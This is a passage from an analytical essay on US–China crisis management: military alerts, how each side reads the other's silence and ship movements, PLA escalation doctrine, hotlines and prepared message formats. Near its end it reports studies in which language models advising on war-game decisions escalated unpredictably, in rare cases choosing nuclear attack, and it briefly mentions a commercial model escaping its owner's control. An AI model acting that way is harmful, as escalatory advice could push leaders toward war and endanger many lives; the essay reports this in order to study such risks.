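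By these tests, starting the bombers' engines in 1980 was a fairly good precaution, because the crews could switch them off again and it committed nobody to anything. Sending up fighters and the president's command aircraft in 1979 was easier to see. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because news of an alert can leak. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter within days of the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists later asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out. He said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

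Phua asks what a government might lose by acting, but not what it might lose by waiting. He does accept that delay can sometimes be too risky and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence. Hart and Goldwater argue for speed more bluntly. Submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts soon after launch, so the United States would have to make full use of the short time before impact. Taiwan's alert fighters may have no time to spare.

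The four questions are therefore more useful to planners before a crisis than to an officer with a few minutes left. Planners can use them to decide in advance which precautions may follow a single unconfirmed alarm. Sending people to shelters and moving aircraft under cover would pass most of these tests. Sending fighters towards the Chinese coast would fail at least the first, and it could wait for a second sensor to confirm the alarm unless the delay would mean losing the fighters.

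## Reading the other side's intentions and signals

Even if every sensor worked and both governments agreed on the facts of the fatal shooting beside the gas tanker, each would still have to work out what the other meant and what it would do next. Each would judge mainly by what the other says, where it moves its ships and how quickly it replies. Washington and Beijing tend to read all of these differently.

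### How a report reaches Xi Jinping

Military reports go from the unit through its theatre command and end at the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Communist Party's foreign policy body. Xi chairs the commission, but the Quincy Institute expects the head of its permanent office to get involved first, and probably to decide whether Xi needs to know. One well-informed Chinese contact said Xi would probably step in only after a death or gunfire. Both have happened beside the tanker. Xi would then make the main decisions alone, after consulting the Politburo Standing Committee (the party's top leadership group), personal advisers and senior officers. The PLA supplies intelligence and advice.

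Information can be distorted before it reaches China's leaders. Officers at every level have reason to delay bad news or leave out their own mistakes, and the unit that caused a collision may also write the first account of it. Military and civilian agencies run separate intelligence systems. Because the PLA can get its version of events to the top leaders quickly and already has operational plans, it may narrow the choices that civilian leaders think they have. The foreign ministry, which is more likely to favour restraint, may then have to argue against a plan that leaders are already considering.

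Chinese specialists have themselves complained about this system. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, reports their view that problems used to reach the top leaders without worked-out options, and that the leaders had to debate what was at stake and whether to believe the reports before they could choose what to do. Some Chinese analysts expected the National Security Commission, set up in 2013, to handle foreign crises. According to the Quincy Institute, however, the commission does not give the leader options as the American National Security Council does. It mainly makes sure that others carry out decisions made by Xi and the Standing Committee.

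Xi has since removed many of the people who would take part. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, normally has seven members, including Xi. Childress (2026), in *China's Window Is Closing. So Is Its Command Structure*, counted two in August. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two after the party expelled 33 people on 29 October. Other key military posts were vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

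A smaller group of leaders may decide faster. Chinese specialists blamed much of Beijing's past slowness on a collective leadership that sought consensus, and Kamphausen says Xi has more influence over military affairs than any recent predecessor had. But the Quincy Institute warns that the purges leave fewer people willing to challenge Xi, or to risk their posts by leading a negotiation that involves concessions. Officers who have just seen their superiors expelled also have more reason to withhold bad news. Beijing may therefore decide sooner than it did in 2001, but with worse information.

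### Why Beijing is often silent at first

In simulations, Chinese players first ask who is to blame, whether the incident was an accident, and where it happened. They also ask when it happened, whether the other side's actions are excessive for what is at stake, and whether those actions coincide with something a third party, such as Japan, is doing. The answers affect who joins the discussion and how Beijing approaches the other government. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders also have to agree on a position and on the situation they want after the crisis before they reply.

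Some of these questions make an innocent explanation harder to accept. Chinese leaders tend to be more suspicious if an incident happens during a party meeting or on another sensitive date. They also often believe that Washington firmly controls its allies, so a Japanese patrol ship that happened to be near the tanker could look like part of an American plan.

Beijing may also stay silent on purpose. Johnston thinks it might decline to open high-level talks with a country that has no claim in a territorial dispute, to show that the country should not be involved. It might do the same after a collision just outside Chinese waters, on the grounds that whoever came so close should call first, although Chinese specialists disagree about this.

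American officials tend to take China's silence in a crisis as hostile, or as an attempt to obstruct a settlement. The Quincy Institute describes these officials as more interested in solving the problem than in assigning blame. Officials with that approach will naturally expect a government that wants a way out to start talking.

A hypothetical example shows how badly an official could misread Beijing's silence. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is preparing to fight at 10 per cent, and Beijing then says nothing for ten hours. Suppose also that Beijing would certainly stay silent that long if it were preparing to fight. If it would do the same in nine out of ten cases when it wanted peace, the silence raises the chance only to 11 per cent. An official who assumes that a peaceful government would stay silent in only two cases out of ten would put the chance at 36 per cent. Beijing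 replied slowly in 1999 and 2001, when it was not preparing to fight, which suggests that 11 per cent is closer to the truth.

At least one Chinese officer has recognized that silence is risky. A teaching text edited by Xu Hui of the PLA's National Defense University lists responses that could make a crisis worse, and the first entry is "no response" (reproduced in Kaufman and Hartnett, *Managing Conflict*, 2016).

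### Words and ships

American crisis managers like to get the two presidents talking early. The Quincy Institute argues that this can backfire if Beijing has not yet decided what happened, because Xi may feel obliged to defend his nationalist credentials with language that is hard to take back.

American leaders also tend to dismiss China's early warnings, and even its ultimatums, as cheap talk unless Chinese forces are moving. They risk repeating the mistake of 1950 in Korea. In PLA teaching, a public warning is already a deliberate step. Johnston summarises a National Defense University text that lists eight ways of signalling, from the least to the most escalatory:

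1. Public statements of willingness to use force
2. Weapons preparations
3. Publicised exercises
4. Redeployment of forces
5. Higher alert levels
6. Attacks on information systems, including cyber attacks
7. Weapons tests and disruption of the adversary's movements
8. Limited attacks as a warning

Johnston thinks the fifth step and everything above it could be particularly escalatory. An American official who discounted the statements and missed the weapons preparations would mistake a large exercise for China's first move, while Beijing would believe it had already given two warnings.

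Chinese leaders may make a similar mistake by discounting what US diplomats tell them, because they have tended to treat the movements of US forces as Washington's most deliberate and credible signals. They have also at times regarded defensive preparations as escalation that requires a response in kind. The US military prefers to move important forces into position quickly so that the president has options. If both governments give more weight to military movements than to diplomatic statements, a private assurance will do little to offset the movement of an aircraft carrier.

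In a 2010s simulation of a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, American players tried to reassure the Chinese side by moving an aircraft carrier away from the dispute. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls that the move deeply alarmed the Chinese players, who believed the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to attack.

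The Chinese players had a point, because an American commander who expected a fight might also have pulled the carrier back to protect it. A move reassures an opponent only if a government preparing to fight would be reluctant to make it. Sending the carrier home might have reassured Beijing, since the ship would have needed days to return. But it would also have left the Philippines with less protection, and Beijing might have concluded that pressure worked. Schelling advised states to visibly reduce their ability to attack by surprise, but this is harder to do when the same ship also protects an ally.

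### White hulls and grey hulls

The two sides also disagree about how much the type of ship matters. Chinese officials see using coast guard and maritime militia vessels, or "white hulls", as less provocative, and using naval ships, or "grey hulls", as escalation. Americans look mainly at what a ship does. Beside the tanker, Beijing might regard an armed boarding by its coast guard as police work, and an American destroyer sent only to observe as the first military move. Washington would see the Chinese coast guard as the only side that had used force.

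Chinese officials and analysts have implied to Johnston that using navy ships instead of coast guard ships in a territorial dispute could count as the "first shot". Beijing might then conclude that the time for crisis management had passed, and describe its own use of force as a second strike. Leaders who had thought they were handling a diplomatic problem might also feel overtaken by events and overreact.

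China's record gives some support to this concern. In a database of international crises that runs to 2007, violence was China's primary response in 50 per cent of the crises where the main threat was to territory, and in 33 per cent of its other crises. But the most recent Chinese case in the data is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, so the figures reflect decisions by earlier leaders.

The distinction between coast guard and navy ships also suits Beijing. Its coast guard already patrols east of Taiwan, while the nearest American ship is likely to be a navy ship. Washington need not accept that a boarding is harmless because the coast guard carries it out, but it would be unwise to send a destroyer without knowing how Beijing will probably interpret it.

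### What Chinese officers write about controlling escalation

Chinese military authors seldom use the term "escalation control". They write instead about "war control", which *War Control* (Laird 2017) describes as a broad idea that includes containing a crisis, limiting a war and keeping order afterward. Laird thinks they want control mainly because an uncontrolled war could wreck China's economy and so threaten the Communist Party's rule. Fear of nuclear war plays a much smaller part in their writing than in Western writing.

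Chinese rules for managing a crisis are largely American in origin. Hu Ping, an officer on the PLA's General Staff, drew up the first Chinese list in the early 1990s, mostly from American books, and some colleagues complained that it was too Western. Later lists include limited goals, clear communication and a way for the adversary to back down without losing face. But Wang Yong, of the National Defense University, rules out compromise on national dignity, territorial integrity and national unity. Wang and a co-author argue that once a crisis threatens China's "core interests", the usual principles no longer apply and China must use resolute methods, though still with restraint. A crisis over Taiwan could threaten those interests almost immediately.

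Kaufman and Hartnett studied more than two dozen PLA writings, most of them from 2008 or later. In these writings, conflict ranges from crisis through military crisis and armed conflict to local war and total war. Some PLA writers call the middle of this range "quasi-war", in which forces may carry out operations that resemble combat although neither country considers itself at war. During quasi-war, the PLA aims both to prevent a war and to prepare to win one. Kaufman and Hartnett found no clear indication of how an outsider could tell which aim a particular operation served.

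PLA authors also want commanders to "seize the initiative", which appears to mean attacking quickly and decisively early in a conflict. Some would allow limited military action before a war to find the opponent's bottom line. A Chinese commander could therefore order a small strike to test American intentions, and an American commander could mistake it for the start of a large attack. Laird contrasts this military logic with George's advice to slow operations down and leave pauses for diplomacy. The Quincy Institute notes that American doctrine also stresses seizing the initiative.

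PLA authors also advise caution. They say that force should serve political aims and that commanders should avoid unnecessary escalation. Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, two analysts at the National Defense University, warn officers not to "treat an isolated incident as a premeditated plan", though in the same article they recommend limited action to test the opponent.

The American studies differ on how well Chinese officers understand inadvertent escalation. Laird found no acknowledgement of it. Kaufman and Hartnett found some general discussion, and a growing awareness in parts of the PLA that a conflict could begin that way. Their account is more persuasive, because they surveyed the literature more widely and Laird, who does not read Chinese, relied on translated passages. Neither study, however, found PLA authors connecting the danger with the methods they recommend.

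Later work suggests that Chinese planners are still confident they can control escalation. Kaufman (2023), in *PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict*, describes a shared belief that planners can forecast and manage a conflict by calculation, and so eliminate human error. NSI's *China’s Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025) summarises a 2025 talk in which the analyst Lyle Morris described a Chinese deterrence strategy of "effective control", meant to guide political and military decisions as a crisis unfolds. Kamphausen cites a 2018 article for the Chinese view that escalation can resolve a crisis, and CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* points to a similar article from 2011.

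Kaufman concludes that PLA planners are more averse to uncertainty than to risk. If so, American ambiguity may lead them to accept the risk of testing Washington to find out what it intends. Yet some PLA writers recommend keeping an adversary uncertain because they believe this makes him cautious. If both sides concealed their own intentions while probing for the other's, a crisis would be very hard to keep limited.

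### How far to trust the games and the textbooks

Much of this evidence has a common origin. Johnston and Swaine jointly led the American side of the simulations, so the Quincy Institute's manual and Johnston's article draw on many of the same conversations. This is partly why they agree, so their agreement provides less confirmation than it seems to.

The Chinese participants were scholars, former officials and retired officers, and may not know what Xi would do. They played in front of Americans, in a project that the Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command helped fund. Any participant who wanted fewer American carriers near China had a reason to appear alarmed by one. The alarm may well have been sincere, but one move in one game can only show that such a misreading is possible.

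PLA officers wrote the textbooks for other PLA officers, so they are less likely to have been written to influence Americans, but Kaufman and Hartnett do not know how far the principles in them have entered operational doctrine. Classified plans would reveal more. The finding about Beijing's silence early in a crisis is the strongest, because Beijing was also silent in real crises. But those crises took place before Xi came to power, and most of the research on doctrine predates the latest purges.

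### Do faster reports help?

Beijing has tried to speed up its reporting before. Under contingency plans that the Central Military Commission approved in 2006, divisions and regiments could in some circumstances skip the next level of command when reporting a crisis. Live video could go further by showing the scene directly to senior civilian leaders. This would improve a system in which subordinates conceal their mistakes, because a theatre command would find it harder to hide a collision or to claim that a ship had stayed still when it had turned.

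The table compares the questions that Chinese leaders tend to ask with what a camera could plausibly tell them.

| Question | What live video could add |
|---|---|
| Where and when did it happen? | Usually the answer |
| Who is to blame? | Some evidence, from one side's camera |
| Could it have been an accident? | Little, because a camera cannot record intentions |
| Are the other side's actions excessive? | Little, because this depends on what is at stake |
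| Is a third party acting at the same time? | Which ships are nearby, but not whether anyone coordinated them |

Video therefore helps most with the easiest question. It could make the others harder to settle calmly, because leaders who have watched a Chinese sailor die may decide who is to blame before the foreign ministry has spoken. If the recording begins after the Chinese cutter crossed the other ship's path, a fast report gives leaders a false impression sooner, and the video makes it more convincing than a written account would.

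Automated reports could add to the overconfidence. Laird finds that Chinese strategists already believe better sensors, command systems and precision weapons have made war easier to control. The Quincy Institute warns that AI can create false confidence in "data-driven" assessments and favour threats over de-escalation. The PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can hold to that position.

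Software could also help by slowing a judgement down. It could mark which parts of a report rest on a single camera, or show an American official how long Beijing took to reply in earlier crises. But people under pressure might not look at these warnings.

Faster reporting may make silence look worse, because it could shorten the time Washington is willing to wait by more than it shortens the time Beijing needs to respond. After the 2001 collision, American officials could assume that Chinese leaders had not yet heard a clear account of it. If American officials know that Xi's advisers watched the tanker incident live, they may expect an answer within the hour, even though the advisers still have to agree on who is to blame, what to say and what outcome they want.

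Meanwhile, American commanders could begin scattering aircraft and moving ships within minutes of the shooting, and Chinese sensors would detect this just as quickly. By the time Xi's advisers asked whether American actions were excessive, they might be judging these movements rather than the tanker incident.

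## Getting a message to the other side in time

Washington could call to explain the aircraft and ships before Xi's advisers drew their own conclusions. On paper, the two governments have many more ways to contact each other than they had in 2001. But Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several crises, and most of these channels were not meant for emergencies.

### Who can call whom

Most of the dates in this table come from a list by the Quincy Institute.

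| Channel or agreement | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line (late 1990s) | The two presidents | Urgent matters of any kind |
| Defence telephone link (2008) | Defence chiefs and senior officers | Calls between the two militaries |
| Theatre commanders' talks | The heads of US Pacific Command and the PLA's theatre commands | Operations in the region |
| Maritime safety talks (1998) | Naval and air force officers | Reviewing past encounters |
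| Notification memorandum (2014) | The two defence ministries | News of major military activities |
| Encounter rules (2014) | Captains and pilots | Safe conduct at close quarters |
| Cybercrime hotline (2016) | Police and security officials | Cybercrime and related matters |
| Crisis communication working group (2019) | Defence officials and PLA officers | Improving the other channels |

Only the leaders' line, the defence link and the theatre commanders' talks could reach someone with the authority to stop an operation. The commanders have so far talked at meetings and in video calls arranged beforehand, and the two sides usually schedule calls on the defence link too.

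The two systems also lack matching posts. The American defence secretary is in the chain of command, whereas China's defence minister mostly handles diplomacy and does not command troops. In 2021 the Pentagon tried to arrange a call with a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, but Beijing offered the minister instead. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, had been in office for more than a year before he spoke to any Chinese counterpart. The purges have made the problem worse by reducing the commission to two members, one of them Xi, which leaves American officers with few people to call.

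Captains can communicate more quickly by ship-to-ship radio. Under the 2014 encounter rules, crews of warships that meet should identify themselves, state their intentions, keep a safe distance and avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar at each other. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015. Officers review the year's encounters at the maritime safety talks, which may improve conduct the next year but cannot settle an incident in progress. Notification under the other 2014 memorandum is voluntary, so the PLA does not have to announce an exercise around Taiwan.

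None of this would help much in the gas tanker case. The encounter rules cover warships and military aircraft, but the Chinese vessel belongs to the coast guard. The other vessel is Taiwanese, and Beijing broke off official contact with Taipei in 2016. In February 2024, two Chinese fishermen died while fleeing a Taiwanese patrol boat near Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island close to the Chinese coast. Local officials and a Red Cross representative took more than five months to reach a settlement. In a faster crisis, Washington would probably have to carry messages between Beijing and Taipei, while Beijing suspected it of dictating Taipei's replies.

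The Quincy Institute objects more broadly that the agreements are "rules of the road" for routine activity and leave out the senior leaders who would make the main decisions.

### One call that helped and several that failed

In October 2020 Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. The Quincy Institute counts this episode among the nine major crises. On 30 October General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Milley later told Congress that he had coordinated the call with the defence secretary's office. The success was modest, because no forces had clashed and US officials had days to notice the fear. Still, this was the kind of mistaken fear that worried Schelling, and a telephone call was a simple way to address it.

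Other American calls went unanswered. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, complained that hotlines to Beijing rang in empty rooms. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, while Washington said it was there to spy. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing refused. The Chinese defence ministry said a few days later that by using force the Americans had failed to create a suitable atmosphere for talks. Beijing refused because it was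 angry and because accepting would have suggested that the two militaries could discuss the shooting calmly, not because the equipment had failed.

Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions for buying weapons in an earlier post. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Beijing said Li would not speak to Austin until Washington lifted the sanctions. The two men did no more than shake hands at a conference in Singapore in 2023. That autumn the Pentagon publicly accused Chinese pilots of "reckless" flying, including a pass within feet of an American bomber.

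Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks at their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023. The top military officers spoke first, followed by defence policy officials and the officers responsible for operations in the Pacific. Austin and China's new defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, spoke on 16 April 2024, the first conversation at that level since late 2022. An American official told reporters that the Chinese were not "asking us for anything in return". According to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Dong declined to meet Austin seven months later, the first breakdown in the talks for a year.

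US officials said Chinese pilots stopped flying unsafely around American forces after the San Francisco meeting. They did not report the same improvement around the Philippines, and Chinese crews continued to hit Philippine supply boats with water cannon. The talks had only just restarted, so they can hardly have caused the change by themselves. More likely, Xi decided to calm relations with Washington, and both the talks and the safer flying followed from that decision. A decision aimed at Washington would also explain why the Philippines saw no benefit.

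### The agreements of 2026

Contacts grew again before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. At a conference in Canada at the start of the month, Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Pacific Command held a first meeting with General Yang Zhibin, who heads the Eastern Theatre Command. *軍方先互動 太平洋司令晤解放軍東部戰區司令員* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), describes the contacts that led to it. Paparo's predecessor had met a PLA general in Fiji, and Paparo had talked by video with the head of the Southern Theatre Command, who then came to Hawaii. The southern command faces the South China Sea, but Yang's forces would carry out a blockade of Taiwan, so he is the general an American commander would most need to reach. Neither side disclosed whether the two men discussed Taiwan, and neither announced a direct line between them.

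CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese account of the military work was more definite. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

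The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a PLA foreign relations bureau, led the Chinese. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Department of War calls these talks annual, but this was only the fourth meeting of a group formed in 2019. Officials at this level can design a channel, but their superiors would make the decisions sent through it.

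The memorandum does not appear to have been signed, and on 15 November it was still under negotiation. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that the two sides hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the work. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a review of the year's military contacts published the day after that meeting, lists the working group, two rounds of maritime safety talks and Yang's trip to Canada, but no signing. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI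 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times (2026) also mentioned a possible visit to China by the American defence secretary and Paparo, which would provide another occasion to sign the memorandum.

The AI channel could be more useful than the memorandum or hardly useful at all, depending largely on what the two governments count as an incident. A channel for reporting that a commercial model had escaped its owner's control would probably connect civilian technology officials, who could say little about an uncrewed vessel that had rammed a coast guard cutter. If the channel covered military systems, its staff would need direct contact with the theatre command and US Pacific Command.

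### Manage crises, or remove their causes?

American officials usually want working phone lines and clear rules whatever the state of the relationship. Chinese officials would rather first discuss why the two militaries keep encountering each other near China. At the 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, said that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

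The argument that safety rules can encourage more patrols is stronger than American officials tend to admit. Suppose that American and Chinese forces meet at close quarters 200 times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision each time, or about one collision every five years. Rules that halved the risk at each meeting would reduce that to one every ten years. But if the rules made Washington feel safe enough to triple its patrols, and meetings tripled as a result, there would be a collision about every three years, more often than before the rules. Cutting the number of meetings from 200 to 50 a year would do more good than the rules, reducing collisions to one every twenty years even without them.

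Chinese analysts sometimes compare crisis channels to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. China was long the weaker side in the Western Pacific, which also gave it some reason to value uncertainty. American captains who were unsure how an encounter would end might keep further away, and a good hotline would reduce that caution. Beijing also fears that agreeing to safety rules would imply consent to American operations close to its coast. Refusing to talk is also one of the few ways it can show serious anger over Taiwan without moving any forces.

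Washington argues that if the two governments had to remove the causes of crises before setting up channels, they would face many crises without the means to handle them. They have disagreed about Taiwan since 1949 and about surveillance flights for decades, and a collision could happen tonight. The suspensions of 2022 also illustrate a practical flaw in Beijing's approach, which closes channels when relations worsen and the two sides are most likely to need them. Beijing cut contact just as its forces began operating more aggressively around Taiwan.

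American officials can add that safety rules need not settle who may sail where. Washington and Moscow disputed almost everything else when they agreed on their 1972 rules, and neither navy withdrew. There is also little sign that channels make Washington bolder. 星島日報 cites a Heritage Foundation projection of only about 14 publicly known American transits of the Taiwan Strait in 2026, well below the level under Biden. Patrols have therefore fallen while contacts have grown, which weakens the seat-belt argument a little, though both trends probably reflect a White House that wants to avoid provoking Beijing.

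The improvement after November 2023 supports part of each side's argument. Chinese pilots flew more safely after a political decision at the top, as Beijing's view would predict. But Washington still sold arms to Taiwan and flew near China, the causes Beijing complains of, so the two governments evidently could make encounters safer without resolving the dispute behind them. Washington's position is therefore more persuasive on the narrow question of whether to have working channels. Beijing still has a fair point about how many patrols to run, which those channels do not address.

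The usual explanation for slow progress, that Washington is waiting on a resistant Beijing, fits 2022 and 2023 better than 2026. According to the Global Times, Xi called in Shenzhen for crisis communication mechanisms and said the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve, which is close to the American position. If the South China Morning Post's sources are right, part of the delay was by then in Washington. Chinese officials may have changed their position because they expect more from Trump than from Biden, in which case they could also change it back.

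### What the Moscow–Washington line could do

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about eleven hours to pass through the American embassy in Moscow, the telegraph and the translators. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, recalled sending urgent messages home by calling a telegraph company, which sent a messenger by bicycle. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link using a pair of teleprinters, with each side typing in its own language. The designers preferred text because it left time to think and could not convey an angry tone of voice.

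The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message, and the two governments exchanged about twenty over six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, where Soviet ships could see them coming, and told Kosygin over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. About an hour later Kosygin replied that Moscow had passed the message on to Egypt's president. Johnson had explained a military movement before the Soviets had to guess its purpose, and Washington would want to be able to do the same with Beijing during a standoff near Taiwan.

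Two days later Kosygin used the same link to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson answered politely and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In December 1979 President Carter used the link to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. A direct line can carry threats and falsehoods as quickly as reassurance.

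It is hard to say how much safer the hotline made the 1967 crisis. Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to stay out of the war and might have managed it through their ambassadors, but that would have taken longer, and the American aircraft were already in the air. The evidence is therefore strongest that a hotline can help clear up misunderstandings about a particular military movement, and there is almost no evidence that it can change what a government wants.

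On the US–Soviet hotline, habit may have mattered as much as equipment. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so each side knew someone was on duty at the other end. Soviet leaders also accepted that answering in a crisis did not commit them to a settlement. Washington and Beijing have a similar line but neither habit. The Quincy Institute concludes that a hotline is not enough and proposes standing working groups of civilian and military officials, who would write common crisis manuals. Much of this proposal came from Track 2 dialogue, or talks involving only private experts. These experts have no authority to deliver an urgent message, but they can work out in advance what one should contain.

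### When events move in minutes

In the invented case of the disabled uncrewed vessel, Washington had two hours to decide whether to send a warship. The next table compares two ways of asking Beijing about the collision within those two hours. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Letter written for the occasion | Prepared form |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and approve the message | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
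| Translate it | 15 minutes | None |
| Find somebody allowed to reply | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Draft and approve the reply | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Translate the reply | 15 minutes | None |
| **Total** | **2 hours 15 minutes** | **10 minutes** |

Exchanging letters takes longer than the time leaders have to decide. Exchanging forms leaves them nearly all of that time, but only because the reply is much simpler. A Chinese duty officer could confirm that the message had arrived, say when to expect an answer and perhaps report that nearby ships had orders to keep their distance. None of this requires Chinese leaders to settle who was to blame, which they usually have to do before they respond. Even a bare acknowledgement would give an American official less reason to read the remaining silence as preparation for war.

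The officer would need permission beforehand to send a standard reply. In a system where subordinates hide bad news, few Chinese colonels would promise on their own authority that ships would hold their positions. Xi would have to approve the replies before a crisis and accept that an officer might send one before any minister had heard of the incident. American leaders would have to do the same, and both sides' leaders would be taking a political risk. If one side promised to hold its ships back for two hours, the other could use that time to tow away the vessel at the center of the incident. A sensible reply would therefore commit both sides to keep clear of the vessel until the deadline.

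Prepared wording also saves time on negotiation. In 2001 the negotiators spent days on how to word the American expression of regret. If translators agree in peacetime on phrases for "we have lost contact with this vessel" or "this movement is a precaution", nobody has to argue over them during a crisis. Translation software could also make a freely written letter faster to send, though a mistranslated apology might cause a longer delay than the software prevented.

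The United States and the Soviet Union set good precedents. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Since 1988 each has run a centre, staffed around the clock, that exchanges notices in agreed formats. Most are routine reports about arms and missile tests, which keep the staff in practice. But a notice can reach a capital and still fail if nobody passes it to the radar crews, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

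The hardest message to design is one reporting that a machine erred. Suppose a software fault steers an American uncrewed vessel into a Chinese cutter, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that Washington ordered the ramming. If 95 per cent of governments with a genuine fault would report it, and 80 per cent of governments that attacked on purpose would claim a fault as an excuse, the message raises the chance of a genuine fault only from 50 to 54 per cent. Suppose Washington also orders every vessel of that type to stop where Chinese sensors can detect them. If nine in ten governments with a genuine fault would do this, but only one in ten attackers would, the message and the order together raise the chance to 91 per cent.

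The form should therefore have room for facts the other side can check, such as the vessel's position, the time its operators lost control and what they have done with similar vessels, and it should leave blame for later. Militaries will dislike sending this information because it reveals to a rival which weapon has a fault and that a whole group of vessels has stopped moving. They may also be unable to confirm a software fault within ten minutes, so the honest message might be that they do not yet know why the vessel turned.

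None of this would be fast enough for a missile crossing the Taiwan Strait in seven minutes. A government can only give notice before a launch, or explain afterwards that it was a mistake and hope that someone on the other side can still delay a response. The explanation would also become less believable each time it was used. A commander could probe the other side's defences with uncrewed vessels and report a malfunction each time, but by the third report Beijing or Washington would have good reason to stop believing such reports, even when one was true.

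## Using AI advice when choosing among options

Even if Beijing replied quickly, officials in Washington would still have to decide whether to send a warship for the disabled vessel, and their staff would have two hours to give the president options. Staff in that position may now use a decision-support system, software that sorts information, assesses situations or proposes options for a human decision-maker. The newest run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who feeds a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

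### How software could save time, or use it up

Suppose the president must decide within two hours, and the staff needs 50 minutes to gather the reports, draft three options and write out the case against each. That leaves the president 70 minutes to discuss them. If a model does the staff's work in 5 minutes and officers spend 15 minutes checking it, the president has 100 minutes.

A model could also give leaders more options to consider. In 1962, good software might have shown Kennedy's advisers on the first afternoon what they needed days of staff work to learn about the air strike. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, run scenarios based on a human exercise 100 times each, while varying assumptions such as the unity of alliances and the leaders' appetite for risk. No human staff could do that in an afternoon. But runs of one model can share the same errors, so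 they are not 100 independent opinions, just as warnings on two screens fed by the same faulty line in 1980 were not independent.

A president could also use a model to check groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to agree before it has tested its view. The president could tell the model to argue against whatever the group favours, which junior officials may be reluctant to do. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) recommend a similar use in human war games, where models would help players think through an adversary's likely responses.

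The same software could have done harm in 1962. If a model had put the air strike at the top of its list on the first morning, Kennedy's advisers might have spent the week refining that plan instead of abandoning it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first proposal even when there is reason to move away from it. Fluent prose can also make a weak argument seem stronger than it is. And the president may lose the 30 extra minutes if officials believe that Beijing's staff has similar software and decide they have to finish within the hour.

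### The first experiments

A model's advice deserves some of this time only if the advice is good. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where eight invented countries, all run by the same model, dealt with one another for fourteen simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations used three starting situations: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people prefer.

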